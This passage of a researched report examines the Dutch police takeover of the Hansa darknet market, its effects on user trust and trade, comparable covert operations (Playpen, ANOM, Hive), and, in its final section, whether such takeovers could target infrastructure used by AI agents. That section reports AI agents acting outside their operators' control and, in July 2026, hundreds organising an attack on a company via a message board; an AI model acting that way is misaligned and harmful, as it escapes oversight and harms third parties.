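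Chua found that AlphaBay's closure did not cause a statistically significant fall in trust on Dream, but that the second stage of the operation, which he calls an "impersonation campaign", did. This is the most direct evidence that the takeover achieved something an ordinary closure did not. The Dutch police did not run Dream, so the distrust had spread beyond Hansa. Statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall, but it does not show that the fall was large or lasting.

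The advantage of established vendors could also have grown for reasons other than distrust. Many new vendors were arriving on Dream, and if they cut their prices to win their first customers, the gap between them and established vendors would have widened even if buyers were no more suspicious than before. Vendors who had abandoned their old names would have widened it further, since they too had no record. The fall in trust in Chua's study may therefore partly reflect the arrival of the unknown vendors in van Wegberg and Verburgh's.

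The estimated value of reputation also depends on how researchers measure it. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimated that a 1% higher rating let a vendor charge about 1% more, although the estimate was imprecise. When they compared ratings and prices without using the vendors' forced move, the effect almost vanished. They also cite a study of another market, in which 10% more positive reviews were associated with prices only 0.3% to 0.6% higher.

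It is also unclear whom the buyers distrusted. A buyer may fear that the vendor will send bad drugs or nothing at all, or that the police will find out about the purchase. *The Risk Creates the Reward*, a study by Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie of 10,465 drug sales on one darknet market, distinguishes between these quality and legal risks. A vendor's good reputation helps protect buyers from being cheated. It is less help against the police, and almost none if they are running the market, because they can record an order whatever the vendor's reputation.

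The risk of fraud may have fallen that summer. *Scamming and the reputation of drug dealers on Darknet Markets* (2019) used the offers on Hansa on 18 March 2017, three months before the takeover, to estimate how often vendors sent what buyers had ordered. For three types of drugs, the average probability that a randomly chosen vendor would do so was over 83%, and the closures of the two markets were likely to raise it by 2.7% to 9.7%. If that forecast was right, buyers became more suspicious while vendors became more honest, which would make fear of the police a more likely cause of their suspicion.

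Chua's measure would miss some of that fear. Buyers who thought the police might be running Dream had reason to avoid every vendor there, so the difference between established vendors and newcomers may not have changed. Forum discussions are a better source for this suspicion.

### What users said after the closures

Bradley and Stringhini collected 2,140 posts and 8,421 comments from two Reddit forums, all written between 13 and 31 July in discussions that mentioned either market. About half the comments were usable; the rest were deleted, irrelevant or too vague to classify. In the week beginning 13 July, users wrote almost 28,000 comments on the forums, more than three times the weekly average.

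After users learned about the police operations, about 85% of the comments that stated a plan came from people who intended to keep trading, down from 93% before 13 July. The share who planned to stop or take a break roughly doubled but remained a small minority. Those who stayed preferred trusted vendors, which agrees with Chua's finding, since people who deal only with vendors they know are placing more value on reputation.

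The 85% figure is based partly on comments from the week before Hansa closed, when users had only just learned that police were behind AlphaBay's closure. Those comments could not have reflected the Hansa takeover, so the share planning to stop may have been higher after 20 July.

In about 19% of comments on whether the operations had succeeded, users said they had, and some called them the most devastating closures so far. Others often accused them of spreading panic. Most users who gave an opinion expected the operations to fail. They argued that the trade had always recovered, that the police were exaggerating the number of arrests, and that the police had collected more data than they could investigate. They were partly right about the data, since few of the Dutch police's records led to arrests.

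Users' worries also changed. Before 13 July, more than 60% of comments about losses or other consequences mentioned money. Afterwards only 13% did, and many more users worried that the police had their data. Some wrote that this was worse than losing bitcoins. Others pointed out that Operation Hyperion had mostly led to warnings.

Many users reassured themselves by blaming the victims, arguing that only people who had failed to encrypt their messages or had left money on the site were in danger. Bradley and Stringhini suggest that people feel safer if they think their security depends on their own actions. This belief would have limited the damage to trust, because users who had always encrypted their messages could conclude that the takeover did not affect them. The belief was also largely correct for delivery addresses.

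Besides telling each other to be more careful, some users wanted markets to stop offering automatic encryption because it encouraged laziness and had helped the police collect data. Others wanted decentralised markets, which would be harder to close, or recommended Monero, a cryptocurrency that is more difficult to trace than bitcoin. Users disagreed about multisig. Critics thought it had failed to protect people's money, and some suspected that the police had used it to infect vendors with malware. The police had in fact done something similar with the backup file. Defenders replied that Hansa had implemented multisig badly.

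The takeover's most distinctive effect was that users began to suspect the next market. Hansa had been the most recommended alternative to AlphaBay, and some users concluded that the police had arranged the whole move from one to the other. By the same reasoning, whichever market people recommended next was probably a trap too. Bradley and Stringhini think this suspicion made it harder for users to agree on where to go. An ordinary takedown gives users no such reason to suspect the markets that remain open.

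Dream's outages also made users fear that its administrators were about to steal their money, so some of the reluctance to recommend the market would have existed even without the Hansa operation.

On the larger forum, 38% of the posts had disappeared, and the researchers could not check whether people did what they said they would. The figures are useful for comparing moods before and after 13 July but are much weaker evidence of how many people stopped buying drugs.

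The suspicion seems to have lasted. In a later report on the previous five years, the security company Trend Micro found widespread concern on darknet sites that the police might be watching or that administrators might steal users' money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* adds that someone had created a site called DarkNet Trust to verify vendors. But those five years also included Evolution's exit scam and other closures, and users complained about login problems and attacks on the sites. The Hansa takeover can explain why users feared that the police were secretly running a market, but much of the other distrust had other causes.

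## What happened to the wider trade

Distrust does not necessarily reduce sales, because a buyer who suspects that the police run Dream Market may still want the drugs enough to order there. Researchers have estimated sales after the closures from buyers' reviews and from payments to markets on bitcoin's public ledger. Both sets of estimates show total trade recovering quickly, but each has gaps that matter for Hansa.

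### Sales in July 2017

A team at the Oxford Internet Institute was collecting data on darknet markets when AlphaBay closed. *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (Dittus, 2017) used reviews to estimate weekly sales from May to July on all the markets the team was watching. Total sales fell in the week AlphaBay closed, and Hansa's sales more than doubled the week after. Within a month, total sales were back to their earlier level.

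The doubling seems to conflict with the total of about 27,000 orders under police control, which implies no rise in sales. Both figures could be right if Hansa took about 640 orders a day before AlphaBay closed and 1,300 a day afterwards. AlphaBay's users would then have added nearly 10,000 orders.

The Oxford chart is better evidence about AlphaBay's closure than about Hansa's. It ends 11 days after Hansa closed, and Dittus warns that buyers often post reviews days or weeks after a sale. Many of the reviews from late July were therefore for drugs ordered before buyers knew about the Dutch operation. If the announcement on 20 July frightened buyers away, the chart would hardly show it. Stanley cites an estimated 60% fall in bitcoin flows, which looks much worse, but that estimate describes the period immediately after the closures and could be the lowest point of a short dip.

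In November 2017, the foreword to *Drugs and the darknet*, a report by Europol and the EU's drugs agency, the EMCDDA, called the closures an achievement but predicted that people in the trade would be "quick to adapt". Europol had helped to plan the operation.

### Following the payments

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) covers a longer period. It uses bitcoin transactions on 31 markets from June 2011 to July 2019 and includes 24 closures. Chainalysis, the company whose software had helped the Dutch police trace Hansa's hosting payment, grouped the bitcoin addresses that seemed to belong to the same owner.

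The researchers then looked for people who had moved. Someone who had used only AlphaBay and first paid into Dream on 8 July 2017 would count as having moved, but someone who had already used both would not. Five days after a typical closure, 85% of the regular users the researchers would normally have expected to see were trading on another market. In the first week, about two-thirds of those who moved chose the same market, usually one of the largest. People who moved had traded a median of $263 on the closed market, compared with $74 for those who did not move.

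This method misses the most cautious people. A vendor who opened a new bitcoin wallet for the new market would look like one person leaving the trade and another joining it. If the Hansa takeover made more people change wallets, the data would show fewer users moving between markets even if nobody had stopped trading.

ElBahrawy and colleagues report that total trading volume recovered within nine days of a closure on average, with a median of three days. They measured recovery with an indicator that stock traders use. It takes the difference between the 12-week and 26-week averages of trading volume, both weighted towards recent weeks, and compares it with a nine-week average of that difference. The indicator rises when trade picks up speed, which can happen while sales are still well below their old level. The decline therefore probably turned around within nine days on average, and a full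 recovery may have taken longer.

The average also covers all kinds of closures. For July 2017, the text mentions only an "abnormal spike in activity" on Hansa and Dream after AlphaBay closed. The totals for individual markets are more informative:

| Market | Period in the data | Bitcoin received, in dollars at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay | December 2014 to July 2017 | $529 million |
| Hydra | November 2015 to July 2019 | $475 million |
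| Russian Anonymous Marketplace | August 2014 to September 2017 | $106 million |
| Hansa | March 2014 to July 2017 | $61 million |
| Dream Market | March 2016 to April 2019 | $60 million |
| Wall Street Market | September 2016 to May 2019 | $53 million |

Hydra, a Russian-language market separate from the Hydra that police closed in 2014, became the largest market after AlphaBay closed. Few of AlphaBay's users can have moved there, since ElBahrawy and colleagues found that people tended to avoid Russian markets, probably because of language and distance. Hydra's growth could therefore make total trade recover even if trade in Western Europe and North America did not.

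Dream and Wall Street Market, two of the main English-language markets after July 2017, received a combined $113 million over their lifetimes, about a fifth of what AlphaBay and Hansa had received. If these figures were complete, they would mean that much of the Western trade never came back. But Chainalysis left out addresses it could not confidently assign to a market, and Dream's record starts in March 2016, although its forum was already open in January 2014. The reviews and the payments are both evidence of a rebound within weeks, but they are not enough to determine whether Western markets regained AlphaBay's level over the next two years.

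Total volume started to fall at the end of 2018, almost a year and a half after Hansa closed, so the takeover is unlikely to have caused the decline.

### Buyers came back sooner than sellers

Total volume can recover even if many vendors leave, because a few large ones do most of the business. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces through Bitcoin transaction networks* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 million transactions from 2011 to 2021 and found that the top 5% of sellers received 81% of all the money. It counted users as sellers if they received at least $100, took in at least three times as much as they spent, and met four other conditions on how often and how long they traded.

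The numbers of buyers and sellers dropped sharply in the last quarter of 2017. The number of buyers soon recovered, but the number of sellers did not. The number of sellers active on at least two markets at once fell by 99% by the end of March 2018, and only two were left three months later. Sellers' typical incomes also fell, by 47% for those who worked only through markets, but later rose above their previous level. The sellers who stayed may have taken over the customers of those who left.

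*Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023), an earlier version of the study, compares trade between sellers in the year before the operation and the year after. It treats payments between sellers as a supply chain, in which, for example, a wholesaler supplies a vendor who sells by the gram. The network of sellers who traded with each other shrank considerably and recovered only in 2019 and 2020, while the network of buyers who used several markets had fully recovered by 2019.

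This would fit a lasting fear of the police among professional dealers, who risk much longer sentences than people buying small amounts of drugs. But two other markets also closed between Hansa's closure and the end of 2017, according to data from ElBahrawy and colleagues. In September, police raided the Russian Anonymous Marketplace, which had received more bitcoin than Hansa. In October, TradeRoute's administrators left with their users' money. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues attribute the fall to Operation Bayonet, but their data cannot separate its effect from that of these closures.

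Some sellers may also have kept trading but disappeared from the data. A vendor who began using separate wallets for Dream and Wall Street Market would no longer appear to be active on both, and one who switched to Monero would no longer appear in bitcoin records. Vendors could have made either change in response to the Hansa operation, in which police collected evidence connecting accounts on different markets. A 99% fall is so large that a change in wallets is a more plausible explanation than a change in the number of people selling.

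### Dream Market after 2017

Dream was the most obvious beneficiary of the closures. Its forum grew from about 10,000 users to almost 20,000 over nine months of 2017. If these were the first nine months, most of the new users joined after AlphaBay closed, because van Wegberg and Verburgh counted about 20 new members a day before July, or some 3,600 in total.

Tavabi, Bartley and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web*, found a similar pattern in posts on 80 forums. Activity on Dream's forum and two related Reddit forums peaked a week after Hansa closed. The researchers interpreted this as migration, but people arguing over whether the police also controlled Dream would have produced many of the same posts.

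Dream stayed open for almost two more years. In late March 2019, after more than a year of attacks that flooded the site with traffic, it announced that it would close on 30 April. Rumours soon spread that the police were behind the closure. In June 2019, *Darknet Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis by DarkOwl, which sells darknet data, said it "would not be surprising" if police had infiltrated Dream months earlier and run it as the Dutch had run Hansa.

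The later criminal case makes that unlikely. In May 2026, US authorities announced the indictment of Owe Martin Andresen, a German citizen, on charges of laundering money from Dream's administrator accounts. They suspect he was Dream's main administrator, "Speedstepper". German police had arrested him the week before on parallel charges, according to the IRS's *German citizen charged with laundering funds linked to prominent darknet marketplace* (2026).

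The Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported that Speedstepper was still unidentified when Dream closed. Wallets holding millions of dollars in commission lay largely untouched until late 2022, when someone with the original private keys moved the money. Andresen then allegedly bought gold bars through a cryptocurrency company in Atlanta and had them sent to his home in Germany. These are allegations, and police could have copied a server without knowing who owned it. But the Dutch had started by arresting Hansa's administrators and taking over its payments, and nothing similar seems to have happened at Dream, so users had probably spent two years suspecting a market that the police did not control.

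### What users and markets changed

Several habits became more common after 2017, though Hansa may not explain all of them. Manual encryption has the clearest link, because immediately after the closure forum users urged each other to adopt it.

Nobody has published a count of how many buyers followed this advice to encrypt their personal details, but an episode on Wall Street Market suggests that many did not. In spring 2019, one of its moderators threatened to give the police the identities of buyers and vendors who had put personal details in unencrypted support tickets. He demanded 0.05 bitcoin, then about $286, from each of them, DarkOwl reported.

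The case that the takeover led users to adopt Monero is weaker. Forum users recommended it in July 2017, and by mid-2018 a market called Libertas accepted nothing else. But Monero would have done little to protect Hansa's users, because the police obtained their passwords, addresses and photographs from the site itself. It would have been more useful to Hansa's administrators, whom the police had followed to Lithuania through a bitcoin payment. Libertas advertised Monero as the "only real way to make anonymous transactions online", a claim about payment tracing that applies whoever runs the market. Arrests that relied on bitcoin tracing, including those at Wall Street Market in 2019, gave users a reason to switch that was unrelated to covert takeovers.

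Libertas was more directly connected to the fear Hansa had caused. In May 2019 it moved from Tor to I2P, a different anonymity network, partly because its administrators believed the police ran every Tor market still allowed to operate. It closed within a month because too few people followed. Users may have shared the suspicion, but for most it was not enough reason to install unfamiliar software.

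People were also trading directly, without a market, long before Hansa. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues found that sellers who worked only this way had been the largest group since late 2013. In *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2022) examined payments between users of 40 markets up to January 2021 and identified 137,667 pairs who paid each other regularly, for a total of $1.5 billion. About 37,000 people had apparently met such a partner while both were using the same market.

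When a market closed, pairs of users who had paid each other only occasionally soon stopped, but regular pairs continued almost as before, which shows why direct dealing survives closures. In 2020, 6,778 new regular pairs formed between people who had met on a market, about two and a half times as many as in 2018. These results do not show that the Hansa operation increased direct dealing. Some forum users said in July 2017 that they would buy directly from vendors they trusted, but the fastest growth came three years later, during the pandemic, and Nadini and colleagues cannot tell whether a payment was for drugs.

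Vendors had also long used signed messages to carry their reputation to a new market. After police closed Silk Road in 2013, buyers checked that a vendor on another market had the same PGP key as before, according to *Online Black-Markets*. Signatures were a good defence against the account takeovers on Dream, because an intruder could not sign a message with the vendor's old key. The Hansa takeover may have made careful buyers check signatures more often.

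One of Wall Street Market's administrators had the same public PGP key as a Hansa account called "dudebuy". Investigators used this match and a series of bitcoin payments to connect him to Wall Street Market, DarkOwl reported. The police would also have found the key in an ordinary copy of Hansa's database, so they did not need to run the site in secret to make this connection.

### Archetyp and the market in 2026

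When Dream announced its closure in 2019, less than two years after Hansa closed, users again gathered on an obvious successor. People on most forums and social media recommended Wall Street Market or a rival called Empire. Wall Street Market grew to an estimated 5,400 vendors and 1.15 million customers. In late April its three administrators diverted between $11 million and $15 million of users' money, unaware that the police were monitoring them.

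The darknet market Archetyp opened in 2020, sold only drugs and accepted only Monero. Vendors from closed markets could keep their reputations by proving their identity with signed messages. By June 2025 it had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings. In the weeks before it closed, pages failed to load and the moderators gave no explanation, so users debated whether the police had infiltrated the site or the administrators were about to steal their money. On 16 June a police notice replaced the home page. German federal police had led an operation in which officers seized servers in the Netherlands and arrested eight people.

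In an analysis for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, Sarah Fares reports that vendors were back on forums within hours of Archetyp's closure, proving who they were and contacting their customers. Many moved to the markets Abacus and TorZon. Within 48 hours, fraudsters had opened a fake "Archetyp V2" and were impersonating well-known vendors. So many people joined Abacus that it suffered outages, and within weeks it disappeared in what many users believed was an exit scam. Fares considers this recovery faster and larger than those after earlier closures.

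Archetyp appears to have been busier than Hansa ever was. In August 2026, German prosecutors charged its alleged operator and said the market had handled about 2.3 million orders between November 2022 and June 2025. That is around 2,400 a day, more than twice Hansa's rate under the police. They estimated the platform's own revenue at about €20 million. Investigators had earlier put its total trade at more than €250 million. A study of bitcoin payments would miss all of this trade because Archetyp accepted only Monero.

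Figures for the whole trade are older and harder to interpret. Nadini and colleagues cite a total for 2020 that passed $1.5 billion for the first time. But Hydra, which German police closed in 2022, had more than 80% of market revenue at the time, according to Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues. If both figures are right, all the other markets together took about $300 million in 2020. AlphaBay alone had been taking roughly $250 million a year, based on its estimated daily sales in 2017. The Western bitcoin trade may therefore have done little more than regain its 2017 size by 2020, though this leaves out an unknown amount of trade in Monero.

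Despite the distrust that followed the Hansa takeover, most buyers were ordering again within weeks. Large sellers may have stayed wary of each other until 2019 or 2020, though the other market closures of 2017 could have been the reason. People still voiced suspicions of a secret police takeover about Dream in 2019 and Archetyp in 2025, but by then these suspicions had little effect on which markets they used. Archetyp's users moved to Abacus within days, as AlphaBay's had moved to Hansa, even though they could not have known who was running Abacus.

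## Other platforms that police secretly ran

On Hansa, the Dutch police replaced the administrators, altered the site, let the trade continue and then announced what they had done. The FBI led three operations that shared some, but not all, of these features. In 2015 it ran Playpen, a forum for child abuse material. From 2018 to 2021 it supplied criminals with encrypted phones called ANOM, and in 2022 it entered the network of Hive, a ransomware group, and stayed for six months. Comparing these operations with Hansa helps to separate the effects of covert control from the effects of a drug market's particular weaknesses.

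### Playpen

Playpen could be reached only through Tor, but investigators found its server through a mistake similar to the one that later led police to Hansa. According to Law&Crime, its administrator accidentally exposed the server's IP address in December 2014, and a foreign police officer noticed and told the FBI. Agents copied the site at a hosting company in North Carolina in January 2015. On 19 February they arrested Steven Chase, the main administrator, and moved a copy of Playpen to a government server in Virginia. They ran it from 20 February to 4 March.

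The most detailed account of those two weeks is in *United States v. Anzalone*, where Saris (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts, heard evidence from one of the FBI agents. Playpen's members mostly posted links to files stored elsewhere, along with the passwords to open them. The FBI left most of these links working because it expected users to notice any big change. It closed a section that encouraged members to produce new material, and an agent posing as the administrator promised that the section would return, but it never did. The FBI also restored a file-hosting feature that had been down when it seized the site.

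To identify members, the FBI used software it called a network investigative technique, which added instructions to the site's content (Torruella, 2017, *United States v. Levin*). When someone logged in and downloaded that content, the instructions made their computer send the FBI seven items, including its real IP address, the type of operating system, the computer's name and the username on it. Investigators could then trace the IP address to a home and apply for a warrant to search it.

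The Dutch spreadsheet also made a user's computer reveal its address, but a vendor had to download the file and open it in Excel. Playpen's members only had to log in and use the site. The Dutch caught 64 vendors with the spreadsheet, while the FBI obtained over 8,000 IP addresses from computers in 120 countries, according to Motherboard's *FBI Hacked Over 8,000 Computers in 120 Countries Based on One Warrant*. The extra steps for vendors probably explain much of this difference. But about 50,000 people a week were logging in to Playpen, so either the FBI's software missed most of them or the FBI used it on only some.

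By the time a court sentenced Chase to 30 years in prison, police had arrested at least 350 people in the United States and 520 abroad. The Justice Department's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise* adds that prosecutors had charged 25 producers of abuse material and 51 people accused of abusing children themselves. Investigators had identified or rescued 55 children in the United States and at least 186 elsewhere. Law&Crime reports higher foreign totals of 548 arrests and 296 children, perhaps because the FBI was still updating its count.

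That is about one arrest for every ten IP addresses, close to the Dutch ratio of arrested vendors to located vendors. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the FBI made more arrests mainly because it located more people. Police in other countries also had more reason to act on a Playpen address than on that of someone who had bought a few grams of MDMA, because a child might be in danger.

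The harm also differed, because most of the risk from drugs bought on Hansa fell on people who had chosen to order them, while the children in the images had no choice. Saris found that while the FBI ran the site, users opened 67,000 different links and posted 13,000 new ones. Agents read all posts and private messages, and alerted the relevant FBI office when a child seemed to be in immediate danger, but they could not recover what people had downloaded. EFF, an American digital rights group, criticised the operation for letting users download thousands of images and for relying on a single warrant.

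The defendant, Vincent Anzalone, claimed that the FBI had also attracted new visitors. The site averaged 11,000 logged-in visitors a week between August 2014 and February 2015, and 50,000 a week under the FBI. Saris rejected the claim because the 11,000 average included the site's quiet early months. The weekly figure had already passed 49,000 in the first two weeks of February, before the takeover. Hansa, by contrast, did grow under the police, because AlphaBay had closed.

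### The Playpen cases in court

Only one Dutch district court is known to have ruled in any detail on the Hansa takeover. American courts examined the Playpen operation far more thoroughly, because it led to hundreds of arrests and many defendants had reason to challenge it.

The defendants' best argument was that the warrant allowed searches outside the judge's district. A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Virginia had signed it, and the federal rules at the time generally limited such judges to searches in their own district, but the software searched computers wherever they were. Alex Levin's computer was in Massachusetts, and a district judge there threw out the evidence because he considered the warrant void.

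The appeals court reversed that decision. American courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to discourage police misconduct, and Torruella saw none here. The FBI had described its plan to a judge in detail and relied on her approval, so any mistake was hers. The court therefore allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Werdene* (2018) went further, holding that the warrant was void and the search had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It still let prosecutors use the evidence.

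Judge Newsom later wrote that the Eleventh Circuit was the eleventh appeals court to consider the warrant. The previous ten had all refused to exclude the evidence, and his court did the same. Since December 2016, the rules have allowed a magistrate judge to approve a remote search outside the district if technology conceals the computer's location. The breach had no consequence in the Dutch Ennetcom case either.

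Defendants also argued that running the site was so outrageous that the whole prosecution should end. Anzalone suggested that the FBI could have replaced the images with legal ones or redirected visitors to a harmless copy of the site. On appeal, Torruella (2019), in *United States v. Anzalone*, wrote that the FBI's strategy "falls close to the line". But he accepted that changes would have alerted users, and noted that Anzalone had chosen to join the site and download the material. The FBI had also considered closing Playpen and waiting for another site to appear within a day. Gert Ras of the Dutch police defended the sales on Hansa with nearly the same argument.

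In *United States v. Pawlak* (2019), the Fifth Circuit also rejected the claim of outrageous conduct. But the trial judge in a Washington state case easily concluded that the government had acted outrageously. He also found that it had improved the site's technical functioning, which Saris had denied, though he and Saris may have been describing the same repair to the file-hosting feature. He still refused to dismiss the charges, and the Ninth Circuit (2019) agreed that even outrageous conduct would not have been enough here to violate the defendant's right to due process.

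These rulings leave the police with wide discretion, but they do not amount to approval. A court can think an operation was wrong and still decline to free someone who downloaded abuse material.

### ANOM

The FBI was involved in ANOM, an encrypted phone company, from the start, so it didn't have to hide a change of control from existing users, as police do when they take over a platform. Agents in San Diego secretly launched the company in 2018, according to The Star's *The FBI’s encrypted phone sting spied on thousands of criminals worldwide* (2021). The FBI (2021) said that it had launched the platform with the help of the Australian Federal Police.

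404 Media's *Cocaine in Private Jets and Sex Toys* describes the FBI as having taken over ANOM, which sounds different from the earlier account but is probably compatible with it. According to an FBI affidavit quoted by GPB, the agencies worked with a source to build a master key into "the existing encryption system". Some of the technology existed before the police version, but the FBI did not have to impersonate an administrator whom thousands of users already knew.

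ANOM attached the master key to every message, so police could decrypt and store each one as it was sent. A careful Hansa buyer could encrypt an address on his own computer before the site received it, but ANOM customers who relied on the phone had no such protection, because the police had designed its encryption.

The FBI needed criminals to sell its ANOM phones. Phones of this kind cost up to about $2,000, and customers bought them only through personal referrals from distributors they trusted, NPR Illinois (2021) reported. One early user was Hakan Ayik, then Australia's most wanted fugitive. Undercover agents gave him a device, and he recommended ANOM to his associates without knowing that the FBI ran it, according to Voice of America (2021).

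ANOM also gained customers from its rivals' closures, as Hansa had from AlphaBay's. Demand grew after European police dismantled the encrypted phone service EncroChat in July 2020, and much faster after the authorities closed another, Sky Global, in March 2021. 404 Media's *Sellers of Anom, the FBI's Secret Backdoored Phone, Plead Guilty* describes one seller's plea agreement. According to the agreement, he told his superiors after Sky closed that he was ready to sell 100 ANOM phones and another 600 later, and he understood that the brands were competing for the same criminals.

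By the time police revealed the operation in June 2021, they had sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups. American University's *Operation Trojan Shield* counts more than 27 million messages and 800 arrests, with seizures that included eight tons of cocaine, 250 firearms and more than $48 million in cash. That is about one arrest for every 15 devices, a far higher rate than on Hansa. Much of the difference comes from the type of customer. Few people would pay $2,000 for a phone to buy a few grams of MDMA, so police had fewer minor users to sort through. Police also had years of conversations in which users discussed their crimes.

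The harm is harder to measure. For about three years, traffickers used a police product to arrange drug shipments and launder money. Officers used the messages to seize some of the drugs, but the published totals leave out those that reached buyers. Police also saw only part of many deals. According to the FBI affidavit quoted by Gizmodo, some users arranged a shipment on ANOM and discussed the proceeds on another brand of phone.

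The Dutch had moved Hansa's servers to the Netherlands, where their legal powers were clearest, but the FBI had ANOM's messages intercepted in a third country. The Star reported that the United States was off-limits to the investigating agents. American privacy law was probably a major reason. The FBI also had to persuade a judge to let it continue collecting messages. According to leaked documents described by 404 Media, it did so by listing the trafficking it had uncovered.

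American prosecutors indicted 17 people for distributing ANOM phones. The eight who had been extradited all pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy, according to the Justice Department's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*. Their pleas avoided trials in which jurors would have heard that the FBI secretly ran the network the distributors were accused of promoting. Like Hansa's moderators, the distributors had worked for the police without knowing it.

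### Hive

Members of the Hive ransomware group broke into organisations' computers, encrypted the files and demanded money for the keys to unlock them. They attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, including hospitals and school districts. In late July 2022 the FBI got into the group's network and began collecting the keys. It stayed until January 2023, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* (2023).

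The FBI had covert access to Hive but did not take it over. Hive's own members continued to run the group, so the FBI did not have to imitate anyone or keep customers satisfied. 24x7's *DOJ Seizes Control of Ransomware Servers Disrupting Hospital Networks* reports that the FBI gave over 300 keys to victims who were under attack and more than 1,000 to earlier victims. A hospital with a key could unlock its files without paying the ransom.

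The Justice Department estimated that the keys saved victims from paying $130 million, the amount Hive had demanded. That is about $430,000 each if the whole sum came from the 300 or so victims under attack. The real saving was probably smaller, since some victims would presumably have refused to pay or negotiated a lower price, but it would still be large even if only half of them had intended to pay.

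An extra day inside Hive let the FBI help more victims, unlike an extra day on Hansa, but it also gave the group time to attack new ones. A decryption key could not make up for the days a hospital spent without its records, or take back data the attackers had copied. Closing the servers in July might have prevented some of those attacks, but it might also have led Hive to rebuild somewhere the FBI could not see, leaving later victims without keys. As with Hansa, the case for waiting depends on what the offenders would have done after an early closure.

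The need for secrecy must have limited how freely the FBI could give victims Hive's decryption keys. If every victim had suddenly stopped negotiating, Hive would probably have guessed that someone had the keys. Official summaries do not explain how the FBI managed that risk.

In January 2023, the FBI, German police and the Dutch NHTCU, the unit that had run Hansa, seized Hive's servers and websites. Victims could use Hive's decryption keys even if prosecutors never identified an attacker, so the operation could succeed without a trial. The official summary does not list a number of arrests.

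### Operations disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, 404 Media's *‘Elon Musk’ Was a Prolific Money Launderer for Hackers and Drug Traffickers* revealed that the FBI had secretly operated a money-laundering service under the name ElonmuskWHM. The service advertised on a darknet market called White House Market and posted cash to customers in envelopes packed with children's books. The FBI ran this one business rather than the market itself, which let it observe people who needed to turn cryptocurrency into cash.

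A British case from 2026 involved a drug market, as Hansa did, but the police may not have run the site. London's police infiltrated AEGIS Marketplace and used its server data to identify administrators, sellers and customers. The site had 30 active sellers and an estimated 10,000 sales in ten months, or about 1,000 a month, which is what Hansa handled in a day. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes website making millions in drug sales* describes the infiltration but does not claim that officers ran the site.

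### The four operations compared

| | Hansa | Playpen | ANOM | Hive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How police gained control | Arrested both administrators, took over their accounts and moved the site | Arrested the main administrator and moved a copy of the site | Supplied the phones with a master key built in | Entered the group's network while its members kept running it |
| Duration | 27 days of full control | About two weeks | About three years | About six months |
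| People identified | Data on 420,000 users; a dozen top vendors arrested by March 2018 | Over 8,000 IP addresses; at least 870 arrests | Users of some 12,000 devices monitored; more than 800 arrests | No total in the official summary |
| Harm during the operation | About 27,000 drug orders | Users opened 67,000 links, mostly to abuse material | Drug trafficking and money laundering; no published total | Attacks continued, but over 300 victims under attack received keys |
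| Disclosure used to spread distrust | Yes | Not a main aim; the scale emerged in court | Yes, a stated aim | Partly; officials also addressed victims |

Hansa had by far the most users of the platforms in the table and the fewest arrests. Covert control gave police records in every case, but the number of arrests depended on whether those records identified a person and whether the offence was serious enough to pursue. ANOM's master key gave police a copy of every message sent on the phones. The software used on Playpen reached only some of the site's visitors, but it did not require them to do anything beyond using the site normally. The Dutch tricks for locating Hansa vendors worked only if the vendor did something extra, such as uploading a photograph again.

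Police let offences continue in all four operations, partly because stopping them would have exposed the investigation. They could reduce the harm more in some operations than in others. The FBI could give a hospital a decryption key without changing anything Hive's members saw, whereas every user would have noticed if police had removed Playpen's links or Hansa's drug listings.

The announcements also had different purposes. According to the affidavit, the FBI wanted the ANOM operation to "shake the confidence in this entire industry", much as the Dutch wanted to damage trust in darknet markets. Officials boasted that they had "hacked the hackers" of Hive, a phrase in the headline of Nextgov's *Justice 'Hacked the Hackers' of Hive Ransomware, Stopping $130M in Demands* (2023), but they also wanted victims to know that help was available. Playpen's members learned the scale of the FBI's hacking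 from a court transcript more than a year after the hacking ended.

Fear of one police operation could give offenders a reason to buy phones from another. The ANOM seller who hoped to profit from Sky's closure had assured his customers that ANOM, which police secretly ran, was safer than rival companies the police had recently infiltrated.

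## Whether the method could work against AI agents' infrastructure

The users of Hansa, Playpen, ANOM and Hive were people, but AI agents now use some services too. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself, for example by running commands, searching the web and posting messages. Agents sometimes act outside the control of the company or person running them, and they then depend on services much as drug vendors do. They need computers to run on, and may also use message boards, stores of stolen passwords, payment accounts or markets. A lawful authority could secretly take over one of these services and keep it open, as the Dutch police did with Hansa.

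No authority is known to have tried this method against AI agents' infrastructure. The nearest precedents are the takeovers of two botnets, Torpig by researchers and Emotet by police. There is also detailed evidence from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents used a message board to organise an attack on a company. No authority was secretly running that board, so any claim about what a takeover would have achieved is an inference.

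### Ten days in control of Torpig

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each computer in the Torpig botnet sent stolen passwords and card numbers to a control server every 20 minutes. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) describe how they took that server's place.

Torpig's operators knew that someone might block their server's web address, so they made the program calculate new addresses from the date. Each week it produced a new name, tried it with .com, .net and .biz endings, and accepted the first server that replied in the right format. The researchers worked out the formula, noticed that the operators registered few of the names in advance, and bought the .com and .net addresses for the three weeks from 25 January 2009. The infected computers then began reporting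 to the researchers. A few hundred did so almost a week early, probably because their clocks were wrong.

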